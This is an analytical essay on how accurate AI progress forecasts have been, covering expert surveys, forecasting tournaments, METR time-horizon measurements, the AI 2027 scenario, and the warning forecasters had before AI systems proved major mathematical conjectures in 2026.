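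| Build a payment site from scratch | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | 2025 | About 0.4 or more |
| Download and fine-tune a language model unaided | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | 2025 | About 0.4 or more |
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2016 | Mid-2020 | Not by January 2022 | At least 1.3 |
| Write a song that passes for a famous musician's | 2023 | Late 2027 | No agreed date | Open |
| Write a bestselling book | 2016 | 2049 | No agreed date | Open |

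The poker and Atari dates come from Zhang and colleagues, who credit Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon, for poker and DeepMind's Agent57 for Atari. The other dates involve more judgment. ChatGPT could write a passable history essay on the day of its release. GPT-4 is a reasonable choice for translation, though earlier systems had done well on some languages and kinds of text. In 2025 coding agents were building working web applications and training small models from short instructions.

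Zhang and colleagues report that the date by which researchers expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam math competition came forward by 29.3 years between the 2016 and 2019 surveys. Respondents in 2019 must have named a date after 2019, so the 2016 forecast must have been 2049 or later. We count DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model, as the arrival of this capability. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best student scored 90.

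According to IT Brew (2024), the 2023 respondents estimated about four years for the song and seven for a bestseller. Both milestones remain open, for different reasons. AI music often fools casual listeners, but passing for a new song by a particular artist is harder, and there is no standard test. A book's sales depend on publishers and publicity as well as on the writing.

### What the scores look like after correcting for censoring

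Seven of the ten milestones have arrived, all earlier than predicted. The median ratio of actual wait to predicted wait is about 0.4, meaning researchers expected to wait more than twice as long as they did. But this median is biased toward early arrivals, because most of the seven would not have been counted yet if they hadn't arrived early. For example, a milestone predicted for 2049 can't yet have a ratio above 0.4.

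Lehmann corrects for this by keeping only the forecasts whose dates have passed. That leaves poker, essays, translation and Angry Birds, with a median ratio of about 0.8. Three of the four arrived by the date researchers had given them a 50% chance of meeting, when two would be expected. Four coin tosses produce at least three heads 31% of the time, so this is not evidence that the researchers were too cautious.

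But the remedy also discards Atari and the Putnam contest, the two worst misses in the table. A different comparison can include them. Enough time has passed for each of the seven 2016 milestones to have arrived within about the first 30% of its forecast wait. If the chance of arrival is constant from year to year, each had a 19% chance of arriving that early, so the expected number was 1.3, and two did. The seven milestones were hand-picked, though, and the early ones are all things a computer can do without a body. The 2016 list also included folding laundry, and a fuller list would probably look less one-sided.

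Zhang and colleagues ran a more careful test of the same kind. They used the respondents' curves to calculate how many milestones should have been reached by 1 January 2022, and compared that with the number actually reached. Censoring could not bias the result because they fixed the closing date and included the milestones that hadn't arrived.

| Survey | Milestones forecast by January 2022 | 95% range | Milestones reached |
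|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.92 | 1 to 7 | 2 |
| 2019 | 1.65 | 0 to 4 | 1 |

Both results are within the range but on the low side. At the start of 2022, the best available scoring suggested that AI researchers had been about right or slightly too hopeful. The test was weak, because the 2016 group would have passed with anything from one milestone to seven. Zhang and colleagues thought that several more milestones might already be feasible, though no one had demonstrated them.

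The closing date also affects the result, since five of the seven arrivals in the longer table came after it. Repeating the test today would be far more informative, because in 2016 the researchers gave 20 of their 32 milestones at least a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. The repeat would still contain fewer than 20 independent tests, because some milestones, such as essays and translation, both came from progress in language models.

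The Atari forecasts also show that researchers can revise their estimates sensibly and still give little warning. In 2016 they gave even odds of reaching the milestone within 17 years, which implies roughly an 18% chance within five years. By late 2019 they had moved the even-odds date up to 2024, which put the five-year chance past a 25% threshold. DeepMind announced its result five or six months later. The researchers may have changed their minds well before 2019, but nobody surveyed them in between, so the usable warning was somewhere between half a year and just under four years.

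### How much the surveys are worth

Most researchers who receive the survey don't answer it. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objects that only 15% responded in 2023, and that people who care little about AI's risks may not have opened it. In 2016 the organizers tried to limit this problem by leaving the survey's subject out of the invitation, and then compared respondents with a sample of people who hadn't replied. The two groups were similar in seniority, citations, gender and country, but that doesn't show whether the respondents held unusual opinions.

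The surveys may also have asked the wrong people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. The bias could also run the other way, because 82% of respondents in 2016 worked in academia, and academics may not know what the leading companies have built. When Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the academics were more skeptical of explosive progress than the people at frontier laboratories, though the sample is too small to show which group is right.

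In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take 74. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference. If the forecasts came from close knowledge of the technology, one would expect seniority and citations to matter more than where respondents had studied.

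AI Impacts' best-known reply to critics, given in its *FAQ*, is that the 2023 survey asked about human extinction and similar outcomes in four different ways, and the median was 5% on three questions and 10% on the other. That is a good answer to the charge that the extinction result depends on a quirk of wording, but it doesn't apply to the predicted dates, which change by decades when the question is reworded.

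In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between researchers' forecasts for milestones and their forecasts for human-level AI. Researchers who expected the milestones early were not noticeably more likely to expect human-level AI early, so a fairly good record on milestones wouldn't show that their dates for human-level AI are reliable.

The organizers have kept the survey questions almost identical since 2016, so any bias that stays the same across surveys largely cancels out when their results are compared. The 13-year shift from 2060 to 2047 is therefore better evidence than either date. It shows that a large group of specialists had been surprised, though not what date they should have given.

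The main date moved only after ChatGPT was public, too late for anyone who wanted advance notice. The milestone forecasts had changed before then. In 2019, researchers gave earlier dates than in 2016 for 13 of the 18 milestones that Zhang and colleagues could compare, even though the new question was stricter because it required a public demonstration. The predicted date for a bestselling novel written by AI moved from 2059 to 2034, possibly because of new language models. Some of these changes could be noise, since their statistical significance depended on the test used. The results were also slow to reach readers, as the paper by Zhang and colleagues is dated June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

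## Forecasting contests and published predictions about AI, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, several organizers have asked for near-term AI forecasts with fixed scoring rules, and a few people have published their own predictions and later graded them. Most of these forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, some by a factor of five, and a few overestimated it.

### The MATH contest

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. MATH consists of written-answer problems from mathematics contests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on subjects from high school to postgraduate level. One of the others tested whether programs could recognize actions in videos, and the other whether they could recognize images altered to fool them. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed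 for $5,000 per question to predict the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

The forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% in the first year, but it rose to 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). They hadn't expected a score around 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was fast. The actual wait was about 0.2 times as long as the predicted wait. On MMLU they predicted 57% and the best system scored 68%. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on videos and somewhat slower on altered images.

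The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, when the record was about 7%, the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. The miss is therefore weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, but forecasters with a longer deadline did badly too. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the MATH score in 2026, and the group gave only about a 25% chance to anything above 50.3%. A commenter pointed out that such a jump had a precedent, since scores on an older benchmark had once gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

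Steinhardt then entered the contest, and his forecasts for June 2023 were good. The MATH result, 69.6%, was slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was slightly above his median. He judged in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two published methods would already have given 74.2%.

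One contestant wrote in the comments that they had skipped a forecasting question about the MMLU benchmark because they had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did. Companies test models before releasing them, so the people with the best information often can't use it in a public forecast.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022 to forecast threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. Some were specialists in a field such as AI or climate, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by 2025. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened in AI.

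| Result | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so each result alone favors the specialists by a factor of two to four. All four results came from better language models, so their combined factor is much closer to that of a single result than to the factor of about 65 they would give if they were independent.

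Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, whereas they had expected too little in AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and specialists expected 600,000, but the machines captured 10,000. The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

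Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions favored these rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

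### The survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers to predict AI progress in 2025, and 421 people did. The research organization Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
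| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

This is the best result any large group has had on AI benchmarks. However, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% and the SWE-bench record to 71.7%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, two-thirds of the ranked forecasters answered after that announcement, so they had to foresee a rise on FrontierMath from 24% to 40%, which is much easier than foreseeing one from 2%.

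The respondents were also an unusual group. Most had worked in or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this after 2030 predicted the benchmark results just as well, so expecting fast progress in general doesn't seem to explain why the group did well.

The largest error was on Cybench, where some respondents forecast too low a score because they thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores in hacking. SWE-bench was the only one of the five benchmarks where the median forecast was too high, and flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the gap. OpenAI found in February 2026 that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's page "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026).

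Their forecasts of things other than benchmark results were less accurate. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on old numbers for OpenAI. The true figure was about $6.4 billion. Even from that starting point, respondents who assumed that revenue would triple in a year would have forecast only $19.2 billion, because revenue actually grew nearly fivefold.

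The respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and it did. But they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

### The time horizon

A benchmark stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the time horizon as a measure that could keep rising. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

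METR pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of a task and h is the 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^k has to equal a quarter. If k is 1, then, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours. Forecasters use both versions, so it's easy to compare the wrong ones.

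METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses other misreadings of the measure. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

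Forecasters mostly care about how fast the time horizon grows. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, but only 131 days since 2023. By May the tasks were too easy to measure the best models well, and METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks. They found that public models' horizons on tasks with checkable answers had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

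The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the early trend to longer tasks is assuming that the horizon keeps the same meaning.

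### The AI 2027 scenario

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI companies might automate their own research by 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, and their median estimates were later, so scoring the scenario as a median forecast judges it too harshly. But it gives many numbers for specific dates, which makes it easier to grade than most predictions of its kind.

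*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which means progress took about 1.5 times as long as predicted. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a pace of 75%. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench, where the scenario predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025 and the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

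The forecast's score on time horizons depends on whether it is judged by its model or by its published curve, which contained an error. The 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace the model implied, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. Readers in 2025 had only the published curve, so 0.66 is the fairer score.

Later data put progress closer to the scenario's pace. By July 2026 its authors' preliminary estimate was that events were moving at 75% of that pace, and Todd cites a range of 70 to 90% from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By September Anthropic had annualized revenue of around $65 billion, while the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion at that point.

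Then, in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI progress more than the scenario had predicted for that date. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months later in the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model had put the chance of this at less than 4%. They therefore moved their predicted dates for superhuman AI researchers earlier.

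That is a large revision to base on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and it heavily redacted its published study, so outsiders can't check the most important evidence.

### A panel of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has surveyed AI scientists, economists, industry figures, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025. Todd joined it that August. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecasting that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

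The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, went out of date even faster. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025, and the question set changes over time. However, a commenter noted that the set GPT-5.2 took had only 15 problems. It solved five, and a score of 14% would have meant solving about two, so the panel's forecast for 2026 was too low by about three problems.

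In April and May 2026 the panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest measured so far was 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

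Growth from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in a little over eight months means a doubling roughly every seven months. That is slightly slower than METR's average rate since 2019 and much slower than its rate since 2023, which would have given 5.8 hours by the end of December, compared with Todd's forecast of six. Part of the jump in May probably came from earlier progress that METR had not yet measured, because it tests models one at a time and skips some. The best models may therefore already have exceeded 1.5 hours when the survey began.

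### Cotra's predictions for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who had come third in the AI Digest survey, published ten predictions for the year. In each of five areas, she named a task she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by December and a harder one she gave a 20% chance. She graded the predictions in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

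| Area | 80% chance | By August | 20% chance | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Win at *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not met |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Nearly met | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
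| Making games | Make a two-hour story game as good as the worst that people buy | Probably met | Make one as good as her favorites | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

People disagree about whether AI agents could write a mathematics paper unaided. Agents had proved new theorems, but several people doubted that they could explain the results well enough. There is no dispute that agents can't yet organize a wedding by themselves. Cotra had not heard of a single wedding that AI had organized from start to finish, even though customers would pay for an AI planner. She thinks that agents aren't yet reliable enough and lack the judgment.

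By mid-August, AI had completed three or four of Cotra's ten tasks. Her probabilities implied 3.7, if each task had a constant weekly chance of being completed. The count doesn't support her conclusion that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her impression seems to come mainly from mathematics, where AI was far ahead of her forecast. She also chose tasks that were easy to specify, and those tend to be easier for AI.

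Her forecast for the 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. She explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019 to 2025 trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she had added a little in case the recent speed-up was real. By early March, after METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought 24 was clearly too low. METR's November figure for public models was up to 27 hours, which at its latest doubling time would grow to about 35 by the end of the year, still within her range. METR has changed its tasks since January, so the comparison is rough, but her original forecast was better than she came to believe.

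### Who was wrong, and by how much

In October 2026 Todd compared how several of these groups had done over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd writes that a reader would have done "pretty well" by expecting something the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long.

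The table runs from the groups that expected the slowest progress to those that expected the fastest.

| Group | Direction | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Too slow | Expected a three-hour 80% horizon by the end of 2026; it came in May |
| Superforecasters | Too slow | Gave an average of 10% to four AI results that happened |
| AI specialists | Too slow | Gave the same results an average of 25% |
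| Todd | Too slow | Two of five formal forecasts far too low, three within his range |
| Cotra | Slightly too slow | Ratio of about 0.7 by her own estimate |
| AI Digest respondents | About right on benchmarks | Revenue was 1.9 times their forecast |
| *AI 2027* | Too fast | Ratio of 1.1 to 1.5, until November 2026 |
| Company leaders | Too fast | Ratio of 1 to 3 |

The order in the middle of the table is debatable, since the groups answered different questions over different periods. The gap between superforecasters and specialists has also closed and may have reversed. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster expected models to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2028, while the median expert expected this in 2030 and the public in 2037.

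Proportionally, the groups that expected too much progress were closer than most of those that expected too little. *AI 2027* was off by a factor of 1.5 at worst, while the 2021 forecasters were off by a factor of about four or five on MATH, and Todd by a similar factor on his 2030 figure for FrontierMath. But the record covers five years of fast progress, which favored people who expected it. Company leaders also know about unreleased models and decide what to build next, so their accuracy about the coming year may not carry over to longer forecasts.

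No forecaster underestimated the pace of AI on every question. Todd and most others correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment by this point. Todd's median forecast for AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may be too high. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by then, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

### Why most forecasts were too slow

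Todd blames his errors partly on not knowing which of two trends to follow. Progress had sped up after 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old rate and the new one. Cotra did much the same, and the panel's seven-month doubling time suggests that its members leaned even further toward the old rate. *METR time horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same figure METR reported in November.

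Expecting a return to the average was reasonable, because a few fast years can be luck. Ray Kurzweil came to expect enormous gains in life expectancy by extending the most recent trend. But putting some probability on each trend would have been better than picking a number in between, because a halfway figure with narrow error bars is likely to be wrong whichever trend continues.

Todd's other mistake was to assume that equal percentage-point gains take equal effort. He had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% might be comparable to one from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. Suppose that a model's odds of solving a problem double every three months. A score of 2% becomes 4% after three months, 7.5% after six and 91% after 27. Someone who extends the first six months as a straight line expects only about 27% after 27 months. When a score is already near 100%, each doubling of the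 odds adds very little to it, which helps to explain why forecasts for a nearly solved test can be too high.

AI scores on a test can rise from near zero to a high level within months, as happened with the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its small interactive environments and leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's "ARC-AGI-3" (March 2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to figures quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). Even by the lower score, leading models' odds of success had doubled nearly eight times in eight months. A team that waited for a score of 10% before paying attention would have had at most a few months' warning of these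 results.

Superforecasters had a further reason to underestimate AI progress. They earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, where the status quo usually holds. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that predicted no change also matched or beat most people across the 38 questions, but it would have failed completely on the AI benchmarks. A forecaster who gives extra weight to the status quo can therefore have an excellent overall record and still be badly wrong about the few quantities that are changing quickly. This explanation fits the 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave to an AI winning Olympiad gold, but nobody has tested it directly.

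### Whether benchmark scores overstate usefulness

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and most can be marked by a program, which is seldom true of real work. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because an employee who already knows the project would be faster. Success rates dropped substantially when METR's researchers judged agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

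The November update included tasks that need judgment, and models did much worse on some of them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Companies improve models largely by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check, so it makes sense that scores on benchmarks with checkable answers rise first.

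OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers rare data on how well agents perform inside an AI company. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). Udinmwen (2026) reports these figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. A 46% success rate on the research tasks implies a 50% horizon of a bit under three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

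Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is much larger at 80% success. He estimates that benchmark scores implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September, 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes on real work at OpenAI. But he extrapolated the 26.7 hours from a general index of benchmark scores. METR had measured a horizon of about three hours in May, which at METR's current doubling time would have grown to six and a half hours by September, about 32 times the real-work horizon. Naam gets a similar ratio, 33, when he compares the same models on benchmarks and real work.

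Some of the remaining gap may come from the tasks. If a fifth of the jobs people give agents are impossible, or too vague for anyone to complete, no agent can reach 80% success at any length. Naam discusses that objection and the possibility that Anthropic's models are far ahead of the ones he could study. His strongest point is that between June and October the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts, which impossible tasks can't fully explain unless they became more common.

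Revenue is the best evidence that models were improving at more than tests. The AI Digest respondents predicted benchmark scores about right but underestimated sales by almost half. If models had been improving only at tests, customers should have been slow to pay for them, and forecasters who relied on benchmarks should have overestimated sales.

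## How much warning there was before the 2026 results in mathematics

In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These results are a good case for measuring warning because forecasters had predicted when particular problems would be solved, and a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Two of the problems are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026.

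On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. By the next day, Rubinstein had run four separate checks without finding an error (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathematicians usually need months to verify a major proof, as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

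### What forecasters expected

Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel were more optimistic than the researchers in the December 2024 survey, whose median date for a problem of this class was about 2054. The median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. For 2030, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*).

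In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before Alpöge's announcement they expected one around 2035 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Specialists' forecasts were no better. William Gasarch studies computational complexity, the study of which problems computers can solve efficiently. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026), he lists his forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in that field. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, but OpenAI published a proof that October.

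| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Even odds by | Ratio of actual to forecast wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a Millennium-class problem | About 2054 | 0.06 |
| Expert panel | 2025 | AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium problem | About 2038 (interpolated) | 0.08 |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Anyone solves a Millennium problem | September 2031 | 0.14 |
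| Gasarch | January 2026 | Unique Games Conjecture | 2036 to 2046 | 0.05 at the midpoint |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | 2040s | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Metaculus | Mid-November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | About 2035 | 0.002 |

The last ratio is even lower than the CIA's five days before the Soviet bomb test.

History gave little reason to expect anything sooner. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) found that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, though the sample has several biases. At that rate, each has about a 0.7% chance of being resolved in any given year. With six Millennium problems left, a forecaster in 2025 who ignored AI would have put the chance of someone solving at least one by about 2042 at 50%. The researchers' date for AI to do so was 12 years later, so in effect they expected people to solve one first.

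### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. These were hard problems written for high-school students, and people already knew the answers. By the end of the year AI had also solved a few lesser-known questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

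The significance of the Erdős results was hard to judge from outside. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website tracking the problems changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of these problems years earlier and only the rediscovery was new. In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician who follows AI closely, still thought the models could solve problems at about contest level. He told Epoch AI that they had not really succeeded on problems that needed creativity, and that they could not do any task that takes a person six months.

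That May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. On 19 July, Alpöge announced that AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. According to the conjecture, if a map built from polynomials has the same nonzero value everywhere for a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, then you can always work out where a point started from where it ended up. The counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different starting points to the same place, as Roytburg (2026) explains in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

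On 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least a decade, and said the solutions had cost $2,000 to produce (Slashdot, quoting Forbes). They came from Astra, a model it had not yet released. Around the same time, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had also tried the Millennium problems, without success, according to Understanding AI. On 28 August OpenAI put roughly 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes, and they solved it within 88 hours (Semafor, *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026).

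On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company described 63% of these problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It had tried about 4,000 problems, so by its own count it fully solved roughly 6% of those it tried. Most took an average of three hours of ordinary computing. Only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for cases that break a rule.

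One of the October papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain numbers, the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on the center line of a vertical strip that runs from 0 to 1. Before October, mathematicians had excluded the zeros only from a thin, narrowing region at each edge of the strip. OpenAI's model proved that none lies to the right of 7/8 or to the left of 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens says he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction".

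Even so, a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis looked a long way off. The zeros determine how much the count of primes can differ from the expected number. For primes below 10 quadrillion (10^16), the October result limits the difference to very roughly 10^14, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10^8.

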